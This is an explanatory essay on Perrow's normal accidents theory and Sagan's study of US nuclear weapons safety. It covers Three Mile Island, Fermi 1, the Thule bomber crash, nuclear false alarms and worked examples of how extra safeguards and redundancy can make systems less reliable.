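# Perrow's Normal Accidents and Sagan's Limits of Safety: when redundancy backfires

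## Why Perrow thought some accidents are unavoidable

Normal accidents theory is the view that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts can affect each other in unplanned ways and which leave little time to recover. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied it to US nuclear weapons and looked closely at redundancy, which means having more than one component, person or system able to do the same job in case one fails. Both argued that safeguards (the backups, alarms, barriers and checks meant to prevent accidents or limit their harm) sometimes help cause accidents.

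According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He came to think that the trouble lay in how the whole system fitted together, whereas investigators at the time usually blamed either a machine or its operator.

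### The arithmetic of backups

The engineering practice he attacked rests on a simple sum. Suppose that a pump fails once in every 10,000 uses, and that a second pump, equally reliable, stands ready to take over. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is the product of the separate chances:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

With a third pump, the chance that they all fail would drop to one in a trillion. Engineers have no hope of building a single pump that reliable, so they buy ordinary pumps and add backups.

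The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the chance that both pumps fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first already has*. If the second pump fails in one of every hundred cases where the first has failed, the chance of losing both is one in a million, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Engineers know this, and use the term common-mode failure for a single fault or event that disables several supposedly independent components at once. Perrow's complaint was that in some systems nobody can list beforehand all the ways one failure might affect another, so nobody can be sure that the simple multiplication applies.

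### Complexity and coupling

Perrow identified such systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a system with linear interactions, by contrast, steps follow an expected order and a fault shows up where people would look for it.

*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's transcript of passages from the book's second edition, gives the example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Trained firefighters later came aboard, opened a door,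 met a series of explosions and retreated, believing that the oil was giving off explosive gas. The explosions came from three "empty" gas tanks stored just inside the door, which had burst in the heat. Oil from the tank could reach the engine room because the two were close together, though no designer had linked them.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow counted the manufacture of fighter aircraft as linear, even though it is a sophisticated process. He also treated complexity as a matter of degree, since linear interactions predominate in every system. Piccard (2011), in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a long summary written for a university course, puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 percent in an accident-prone system and 99 percent in a safer one.

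Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method works, and there are few spare supplies or people. Loose coupling allows delay, reordering and substitution. The difference between tight and loose coupling can be a matter of minutes. Perrow noted in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the steam generators in that plant's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in designs from other firms.

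People running a loosely coupled system can improvise when something breaks. A tightly coupled system depends mostly on buffers and backups that its designers built in advance for failures they foresaw. If the system is also interactively complex, it produces failures that those safeguards weren't designed to handle.

Perrow arranged systems on a chart with interactions along one axis and coupling along the other. One example from each quadrant gives the idea:

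| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

Perrow explained several of these placings in his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. A failing dam may be impossible to save, but everyone can understand what is happening to it. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can replace an absent dean and delay or retract a mistaken decision. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have failures that operators can neither understand nor stop in time. The axes have no units, and a system's position can change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes for aircraft were feasible.

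Perrow thought better management could not easily make a system safe if it was both complex and tightly coupled. A tightly coupled system needs centralized control, because events move fast and only the people at the top of the organization see the whole. But a complex system needs decentralized control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of small, odd failures as they appear. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to do both.

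### What counts as a normal accident

A normal accident, or system accident, results from several failures interacting in an unanticipated way. Perrow contrasted it with a component failure accident, which can also involve several failures, but ones "linked in an anticipated sequence", as Piccard quotes from the book. If a wing bolt snaps and the wing comes off, that is a component failure accident, however many people die, because any engineer could have traced the sequence beforehand.

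Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and by Piccard's account Perrow guessed that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 a year, almost all of them minor. Most of the famous disasters were not system accidents either. In 2001, Perrow wrote that the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did not truly qualify, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. With these excluded, his theory depends heavily on the case that prompted it.

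### Three Mile Island

Most of the following sequence comes from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian reactors. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 involve safety equipment or its indicators.

1. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. This was ordinary production equipment, and the shutdown worked, but a reactor core goes on giving off heat after the chain reaction stops.
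2. A backup water supply should have taken over. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the regulator issued eight days later, reported that both trains of this supply were valved out of service. Workers had closed the valves during maintenance two days earlier, according to Piccard, and a repair tag was hiding one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. One maintenance job had disabled both halves of a redundant safeguard.
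3. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to let it off. The valve, a safety device, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
4. Instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed.
5. No instrument measured the water level around the core, because in normal running the vessel was always full. The staff relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure, and that level was high.
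6. The falling pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so the staff turned them off. Emergency cooling water was meanwhile threatening to fill the pressurizer completely, which their training told them to avoid, and they cut back the flow. Here the safeguard worked and the operators, misled by their instruments, overrode it.
7. The water level fell and the core overheated. Over half of it melted. The releases of radioactivity were small, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

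Perrow reported that the relief valve had failed once before at the same reactor, and that the plant had then installed the indicator light at step 4 to show the valve's position. To save money, the plant used a light that showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve had responded. Without the light, operators would at least have known that the position was uncertain. Perrow later counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device, evidently this light. Each would have been easy to handle alone, but according to Piccard's summary, all four occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

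The President's Commission on the accident put most of the blame on the operators for reducing the emergency cooling. Perrow answered that the operators had to decide before they could know what kind of accident they were in. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, had disagreed about what to do. Afterwards the company issued new instructions to keep the water flowing. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, so the company moved back towards the old instructions.

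### Were the warnings there?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, rejected Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island, the best case for Perrow's theory. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) argued that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He added that his explanation takes the blame off front-line operators just as well as Perrow's does, which removes one of the theory's attractions.

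Much of the evidence for this objection appears in Perrow's own 1981 article. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the faulty valve in time, partly because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate, and he wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo passed between departments for many months and reached the plants only after Three Mile Island. Separately, Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, wrote a report describing almost exactly how such an accident would unfold. The report reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April, and the company replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.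 The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls the response to Davis-Besse the most notorious of the industry's blind spots.

Perrow knew all this but discounted it, arguing that a warning stands out from the others only after an accident has shown that it mattered. The NRC received about 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable system for analyzing them. The manager who delayed acting on the memo had other safety work that looked more urgent, some of it resulting from new NRC standards.

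That answer is fair to the manager but weak as a defence of the theory. Perrow's definition requires the interaction to be unanticipated, yet Michelson's report and the Davis-Besse memo had described this one, in which a valve sticks, the water level misleads the operators and they reduce the cooling. Some engineers in the industry had therefore anticipated what the operators in the control room did not. Three Mile Island fails to show that complexity made *this* accident unavoidable, since a letter to the plants might well have prevented it. Perrow's case then rests on the claim that, with thousands of reports a year and no way to rank them, people will sooner or later overlook one that matters. That claim is plausible, but it makes the accident depend on how well an industry handles information, which an industry can improve.

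### A safety part that caused a meltdown

Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium, is a simpler example of a safeguard doing harm. Its designers placed six cone-shaped guides below the core to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown, making it less likely to restart a chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point, protected the guides from the fuel's heat. Piccard reports that the builders added the liners because a safety committee insisted, and that the blueprints did not show them.

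In October 1966, as operators were raising the Fermi reactor's power, zirconium that had torn loose blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. The NRC's *Fermi* page mentions one loose plate, while the Union of Concerned Scientists counts two liners. The latter's *Meltdown Proof* dates the accident to October 5 and reports that two fuel assemblies lost about 97 percent of their sodium flow, which melted nearly 40 percent of one and about 25 percent of the other. Radiation monitors sounded, the operators shut the reactor down by hand, and no abnormal release followed.

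The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident, according to the NRC, contrary to some retellings that it never ran again. Workers had by then found the cause, cleaned up and replaced the fuel. Its owner decided in November 1972 to close it, when the core was nearing the end of its useful life and there was not enough money for a new type of core.

Perrow classed Fermi 1 as a component failure accident, since a badly fixed liner came off and blocked a channel. The case still supports him on a narrower point, because the liners were there only to limit a meltdown, and adding them created a new way for a partial one to happen. It cannot show that the liners made the reactor more dangerous on balance, because no one knows how much they would have helped in the larger meltdown they were meant for.

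### Safeguards as new routes to failure

Perrow concluded from cases like these, in *Normal Accidents*, that typical precautions, by adding to complexity, may help create new categories of accident. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and eleven can form 55, so adding one valve to a ten-part system creates ten new pairings that someone should check. Most will never matter, but a designer who adds the valve to deal with one known danger seldom has time to examine all the rest. The number of groups of three or more parts grows even faster.

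Engineers had warned before Perrow that components added for safety can cause failures. Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who observed that the standard remedy for common-mode failures was to add components, and that the added complexity was a main source of those failures. *Normal Accidents* (Charles Perrow, 1999) also describes a case from the American space program, in which a testing device fitted to a Ranger probe for safety short-circuited and drained the probe's power by the time it reached the moon. The engineer who told the story warned that more redundancy also means more chances for equipment to switch on unintentionally.

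Perrow acknowledged that backup systems, good equipment and training "all help prevent accidents", but he argued that they cannot eliminate the risk and occasionally add to it. His theory does not establish whether a particular backup does more good than harm.

### What "inevitable" means

Perrow used "normal" to describe something inherent in a system, and warned that it was "not a statement of frequency". He pointed out that dying is normal even though people do it only once.

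If an accident has a fixed chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. If a country has 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year, it should expect one about every ten years. If the chance is one in a million, it should expect one about every 10,000 years, which is too rare to trouble an energy minister even though the accident is still "inevitable".

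In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and predicted about sixteen more over the next 400 reactor-years, or one for every 25 years that a reactor runs. He extrapolated this rate from the record, and his theory doesn't depend on it. He also thought that the rarity of such accidents gave the country another "five or ten years of grace". That period has lasted far longer, and the NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor. This doesn't refute the theory, because the theory doesn't specify an accident rate, but the lack of a rate also makes it hard to test.

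### Abandon, restrict or keep

Without a rate, Perrow could not multiply the chance of an accident by its cost, and he distrusted analysts who claimed to do so. He ranked technologies instead by how catastrophic their accidents could be and by how much the alternatives would cost. In Piccard's summary, the ranking gave three groups:

- Nuclear power and nuclear weapons combine enormous potential for catastrophe with affordable alternatives, and society should abandon them.
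- Some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA deserve strict limits, because their benefits justify some risk and considerable effort could make them safer.
- Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic are worth keeping and improving.

Perrow's verdicts on which systems to keep depended on how much harm an accident could do, as well as on complexity and coupling. His first chart places both chemical and nuclear plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but he would have kept chemical plants because he expected their accidents to kill hundreds, while a reactor accident might kill many thousands and harm people not yet born. By 2001 he also accepted complete redesign as an option for the worst systems, to make them more linear and more loosely coupled, and thought engineers might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. High-reliability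 theorists, who hold that good organizational design and management can keep hazardous systems extremely safe, see less need to give up any of them.

The verdict on nuclear power is also the weakest part of the book. A 1985 law-journal review, also titled *Normal Accidents*, criticised Perrow's economics as vague and his count of victims for leaving out everyday pollution. The omission matters because he named "safe coal-fired plants" among the alternatives to nuclear power. Coal plants do much of their damage through routine emissions, so a comparison that counts only accidents will favour them regardless of how safe reactors are.

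## Sagan's test of the theory on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear arsenal, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Three Mile Island could not be a fair test because the accident had prompted the theory.

According to Purcell's (1999) review of *The Limits of Safety* for a military medical journal, the book opens by looking at accidents and organizational learning through two opposing theories, normal accidents theory and high-reliability theory. Sagan worked out what each theory would predict about an organization that handles nuclear weapons, then checked the predictions against military records, many of them formerly classified. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), he wrote that high-reliability theorists expect well-designed organizations to "compensate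 for well-known human frailties". These theorists do not assume that people are perfectly rational.

### Opposing predictions

Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's table of the two theories. In shortened form it runs as follows:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can organizations prevent serious accidents? | Yes, with good design and management | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
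| How much does safety count? | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
| What does redundancy do? | It makes "a reliable system out of unreliable parts" | It often causes accidents, by making the system more complex and opaque and by encouraging risk-taking |
| Who should make decisions? | People on the spot, who can respond quickly to surprises | Complexity calls for people on the spot and tight coupling for people at the center, and the two conflict |
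| Does a strong culture help? | Yes, staff learn to respond in uniform and appropriate ways | It takes military discipline and isolation, which are incompatible with democratic values |
| Does training help? | Yes, constant practice and simulation keep reliability high | Nobody can train for events that are unimagined, too dangerous or politically unpalatable |
| Do organizations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error, helped by simulation | Denial of responsibility, faulty reports and rewritten history cripple learning |

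Perrow wrote that backups occasionally add to the risk, but according to the table's row on redundancy, they "often" cause accidents. A handful of cases can show that a backup can cause an accident, but showing that this happens often would require a count of the occasions on which backups helped.

Sagan considered the nuclear arsenal a hard test of Perrow's theory. Its leaders had the strongest possible reason to avoid an accident, the military spent freely on backups, and its staff were disciplined, heavily trained and isolated from civilian life. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, refers to the arsenal's "apparently excellent safety record". If Perrow's predictions held there, they would probably also hold in organizations without these advantages. According to lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, Sagan began the research believing that a serious nuclear accident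 was unlikely and that redundancy gave adequate protection.

However, the case was hard only because of that record. The arsenal had the kind of structure Perrow worried about, with warning equipment, command posts and weapons linked together and only minutes to respond. Because no catastrophe had happened, Sagan could not test the table's first row directly. His evidence bears mainly on the rows about redundancy and learning.

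### A bomber as a backup

Sagan devoted his chapter on redundancy to a bomber that crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland in 1968. The base housed a radar meant to give early warning of Soviet missiles. If its link to the North American air defense command (NORAD) went dead, NORAD officers would have to decide whether a cable had failed or a Soviet strike had destroyed the base. The radar could also give a false warning, as a radar in Greenland did in 1960 when it picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive.

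Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, therefore began in 1961 to keep a B-52 circling near Thule. Its crew could see whether the base was still there and report by radio. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes this watch as part of a larger program that kept up to 12 armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. The bomber at Thule carried hydrogen bombs like the others, although it did not need them to watch the radar.

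The watch soon proved useful. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of false alarms follows Sagan's book where sources disagree, describes what happened on the night of November 24, 1961:

1. Every line between SAC headquarters and NORAD went dead at once, which also cut SAC off from the early-warning radars. The lines included commercial telephone circuits, and SAC had understood them to be independent of each other.
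2. SAC's commander could think of two explanations, enemy action or the simultaneous failure of every line. The second looked like an extraordinary coincidence.
3. SAC alerted its bases across the United States. Bomber crews started their engines, with instructions not to take off without further orders.
4. SAC reached the B-52 near Thule by radio. Its crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place.

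All the lines ran through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. This common-mode failure was dangerous because SAC trusted its backups. If there had been only one line, its failure would have looked like an ordinary fault. But SAC discovered the error through another backup, the bomber, because it was physically separate from the telephone network.

### The Thule crash

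On January 21, 1968, the B-52 on watch carried four hydrogen bombs and seven men, including an extra pilot. According to USAF Nuclear Safety (1970), an Air Force magazine, he was there so that the regular crew could rest. Before take-off he had put three cloth-covered foam cushions on a heating vent under a seat on the lower deck, and a fourth cushion went under the seat soon afterwards.

Some hours into the flight, the extra pilot took the copilot's place. The cabin was cold, so he opened a valve to draw hot air from the engines. The heater malfunctioned and barely cooled this air before it reached the cabin, and the cushions caught fire. The navigator searched the lower deck twice before finding the flames behind a metal box. The crew emptied their extinguishers, lost electrical power and could no longer read their instruments through the smoke. They had asked to land at Thule, but bailed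 out over the base instead. Six survived. The copilot, who had given up his ejection seat to the extra pilot, died trying to leave through a hatch.

The empty plane flew on, turned and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles west of the base. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, which broke the bombs apart and scattered plutonium over the ice. There was no nuclear explosion. American and Danish workers spent months removing contaminated ice and wreckage, but never accounted for the fusion stage of one of the bombs.

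### Three signals with one cause

Sagan asked what NORAD would have seen if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion at or near the base. By the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's account, NORAD had three ways of checking on Thule:

- Direct radio contact with the base would have gone dead.
- A "bomb alarm", a sensor built to report the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast destroyed it, would have shown red.
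- The B-52, which relayed messages by another route, would have been silent.

A Soviet nuclear strike on the base and the bomber would have produced the same three signals. Officers in Washington would have struggled to guess the true cause, because the map of flight routes that the president had approved showed no bomber near Thule. SAC had decided that civilian officials did not need to know about the watch.

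Some invented numbers show how arming the bomber could cancel its benefit as a third check. Suppose that each of the three checks has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of wrongly indicating an attack, and that these errors are independent. Without the bomber, the other two checks would both be wrong on one day in a million. Adding an unarmed plane would cut this to one day in a billion. But if the plane is armed and has a one-in-a-million chance each day of crashing near the base and setting off a bomb, all three checks will give false signals together on about one day in a million, the same rate as with no bomber. If the daily chance of such a crash were one in a hundred million, the armed bomber would still have been a large improvement, but nobody knew the real figure.

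The danger at Thule depended above all on whether a crash could cause a nuclear explosion. USAF Nuclear Safety said there was "of course" no such explosion, since the design of the weapons ruled it out. But according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, nobody could then guarantee that the bombs were "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive would not start a nuclear one. At Thule, the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Still, the Air Force's "of course" looks too confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of declassified safety histories, studies at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, identified four nuclear weapon systems in the mid-1970s that needed urgent review because of the danger of accidental detonation, though this does not show that the Thule bombs were among them.

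Sagan's counterfactual also requires that the crash happened close enough to disable the base, and that commanders acted on what they saw before data from other warning radars could reassure them. The scenario depends on several uncertain steps, and the last, a decision to retaliate over a single explosion in Greenland, is the hardest to judge.

SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert planes the day after the crash. A monitoring flight for Thule still existed in 1969, but it carried no bombs. Removing the bombs kept the benefit of the backup and eliminated the danger Sagan identified. The mistake was therefore to use a check that could itself cause the event it was meant to rule out. The case doesn't show that having a third check on the radar was wrong.

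### A bear and a computer chip

In the Thule scenario, a safeguard might have sent a false signal after an accident, but one at Volk Field in Wisconsin actually sent a false signal without an accident. Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. The alarm at Volk Field was miswired, so instead of warning of an intruder it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off.

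The intruder was a bear, but the pilots knew there would be no practice drills at that level of alert and believed that war had begun. The command center called Duluth and learned of the error while the aircraft were starting down the runway. A car raced out and signalled them to stop.

Interceptors are built to shoot down bombers, so their take-off would not in itself have been an attack on the Soviet Union. But the incident is clearer evidence than Thule in one respect, because here the interaction took place. Linking the alarms was a sensible precaution against coordinated sabotage, but it also meant that one bad connection in Wisconsin could turn a disturbance in Minnesota into an order for interceptors to take off.

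The false warning of June 3, 1980, began in the computers that carried warnings to the command posts. According to Borning (1987), the displays at SAC showed missiles launched from submarines, then more of them 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine launches. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.

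PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that a display might show two missiles, then none, then 200, and that the displays at different command posts did not always match. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat, checked the raw data from the warning sensors and found no missiles. The false warning recurred three days later, and investigators traced it to one failed computer chip.

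Several command posts had received the warning, but a single chip could mislead them all, so they were not independent sources. The sensors did not depend on the chip, and checking them settled the matter. This part of the episode is fair evidence for high-reliability theory. It also helped that the displays disagreed. If the faulty chip had produced the same plausible number everywhere, the officers would have had less reason to doubt it.

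### Why near misses taught so little

The military's responses to false alarms and accidents give some support to Sagan's pessimism about learning. In August 1962, a navigation error took a B-52 on airborne alert to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. SAC decided to move the route but had not issued the orders when the Cuban crisis began in October, and its bombers flew the old route throughout the crisis.

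Other mistakes were repeated years later. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida, after a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba ran just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. On November 9, 1979, displays at four command centers showed a full-scale Soviet attack because an exercise tape was running on NORAD's computers. The government built a separate site for running such tapes only after this second incident. That removed one cause of false warnings, but others remained. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, counts three more malfunctions of the US warning system within months.

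The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also lists a false alarm from October 1973, when US forces were on alert during a war in the Middle East. Mechanics repairing a klaxon at an air base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer called them back. As at Volk Field, crews of nuclear-armed aircraft had responded to a false alarm during a crisis, though the cause was different.

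Sagan attributed this record largely to the interests of the people involved. Those who knew most about an error could expect to be blamed for reporting it, and commanders wanted to protect their units' reputations. The book's description in the library catalog WorldCat lists "incomprehension, political maneuvering, and even cover-ups" among the obstacles to learning. Borrie also reports that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted Sandia's proposals for extra safety devices in warheads because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons.

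Thule shows several of these pressures. In 1966 another B-52 had crashed, at Palomares in Spain, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed ending the airborne alert. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and a compromise kept four bombers a day in the air. After the 1968 crash, US officials said the plane had been diverted to Thule in an emergency, which concealed its regular mission there. Two years later USAF Nuclear Safety closed an account of the clean-up with the words "Mission completed in an outstanding manner." The clean-up may have deserved the praise, but an organization that remembers an accident mainly as a successful recovery has less reason to ask why it was flying the bombs there.

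The evidence shows that the military learned from some incidents. After a test launch from Florida alarmed a radar crew in October 1962, new orders required that the radar sites receive notice of future launches. The separate site for test tapes and the removal of bombs from alert aircraft were also real improvements. The military usually repaired the particular fault that an incident had exposed. It was much slower to look for other faults of the same kind, which is a narrower failure than the word "cripples" in Sagan's table suggests.

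### What a near miss proves

None of these incidents ended in an accidental nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan credited individual good sense, restraint by people outside the organization and a good deal of luck. Leveson (2020), an engineer who works on the safety of complex systems, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that false alarms led to no loss mostly because engineers had designed the systems very conservatively. To prevent accidental detonation, for example, they relied on simple mechanical devices and on the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. On her reading, the last barrier held in the near miss at Thule, as its designers intended.

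The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. With a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, it would have been 99.8 percent. Survival is only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk, so the record is very weak evidence for either estimate. It is stronger evidence against much higher risks. At 1 in 10 each time, the chance of surviving all 20 would have been about 12 percent.

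How each incident ended is more informative. In 1961 and 1980, people got correct information from a source independent of the fault. Both cases count in favor of well-designed redundancy, even though the faults were in a shared relay station and a shared chip. At Volk Field, a telephone call revealed the error, but a driver had to reach the runway in time to stop the aircraft. High-reliability theorists could call this the flexible, on-the-spot response they recommend, while Sagan could answer that no sensible designer would rely on it. At Thule, no safeguard kept the burning plane away from the base, and only the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion when it crashed.

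Sagan also looked for cases in which something went wrong. A backup that works leaves little trace in an archive, so the book could not measure how often redundancy helped. The search probably also missed some false alarms that remain classified or were never reported, which would make failures look rarer than they were.

Sagan argued that people who expect indefinite safety should have to prove it, and not "refer back to a perfect safety record that never really existed". His archival work shows that the record was indeed far less clean than the public had believed. Placing the burden of proof on the optimists is a judgment about stakes, and a reasonable one when a single error could kill millions. But a failure to prove that the arsenal is safe does not prove that a disaster is inevitable. Podvig (2025), writing about the Soviet arsenal, makes the more limited claim that avoiding a catastrophe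 so far does not rule one out. The American near misses support that claim and Sagan's finding that a backup can create a false warning, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe was.

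## Three ways an extra safeguard can lower reliability

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, and he used this example to describe three ways redundancy can backfire. An extra component can introduce a common-mode failure. It can cause social shirking, where people take less care because they believe others will cover for them. It can also cause overcompensation, where people take more risk because they believe a safeguard makes it safe to do so.

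Common-mode failures affect redundancy in two ways. Some faults would exist even without a backup and disable every unit at once, which limits how much backups can help. The backup itself introduces other faults, and these can make the system less reliable than it was without one.

### Faults that backups share

Suppose that each unit fails with probability *p*, and that a share *b* of those failures disables all the units together. With *n* units, the chance of losing them all is about

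*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ

The first term is the shared fault, which stays the same however many units there are. The second is the chance that every unit fails separately. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, puts common causes at typically one tenth of all failures. For a unit that fails once in 100 uses, that gives:

| Units | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if a tenth of failures are shared |
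|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The second unit is well worth having. The third removes only about 7 percent of the remaining risk, and adding more units cannot bring the risk below 1 in 1,000. Jones likewise concludes that more than two or three identical units usually add little. In this formula an extra unit never increases the risk, though it may waste money.

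The European rocket Ariane 5 had backups of this kind on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, measured its position and movement. About 37 seconds after the launch sequence began, both stopped working at almost the same time. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that ran on both of the rocket's inertial reference units. The software tried to convert a number too large for the new format, and each unit shut down, as its specification required. The standby unit shut down first, so no backup was left when the active unit did the same. The faulty calculation was part of a routine for aligning the units before lift-off. Engineers had kept the routine running in flight because the earlier Ariane 4 needed it for a short time,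 though Ariane 5 did not.

The backup may have contributed to the failure. The designers had allowed a unit to shut down because they were counting on a second one. The board explained that the programme's engineers thought mainly about random hardware faults, for which it is sensible to switch off the damaged unit and use the other. Here the rule switched off two healthy units. The board pointed out that the computers could instead have kept supplying their best estimates.

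### Faults that a backup brings with it

Sagan illustrated the more harmful effect with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the plane in this way.

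If one working engine is enough to fly on, the plane is lost either when at least one engine fails destructively or when every engine fails harmlessly. The chance of losing it is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.4*p*)ⁿ + (0.6*p*)ⁿ

With an unrealistically high failure rate of one engine in ten per flight, chosen to make the pattern visible, the results are:

| Engines | Chance of losing the plane |
|---|---|
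| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% |

Two engines are best, because a third reduces the chance that all the engines fail harmlessly by about 0.3 percentage points but increases the chance of a destructive failure by about 3.7 points.

The result also holds for figures below 40 percent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, supposes that only one failed engine in ten explodes, and finds that two engines are still safer than four. On his numbers, the risks are about 2.8 and 3.9 percent. More reliable engines strengthen the case against adding a third. If each engine fails on one flight in 10,000, a third engine reduces the risk only if fewer than about one failure in 10,000 is destructive, because the other two will almost never fail together. According to Sagan, Boeing similarly judged that two engines on its 777 carried a lower risk of serious accidents than three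 or more.

One such failure caused a crash in July 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but shrapnel had cut all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. By Downer's account, the aviation industry had considered the loss of all three impossible and had not trained crews for it. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines, and saved some of the passengers. The loose liners at Fermi 1 and the armed bomber at Thule were also safeguards that could start an accident.

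An insider, a guard who is working with the attackers, is the equivalent of the exploding engine. If one guard in 1,000 were an insider, a force of five would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 about a 2 percent chance.

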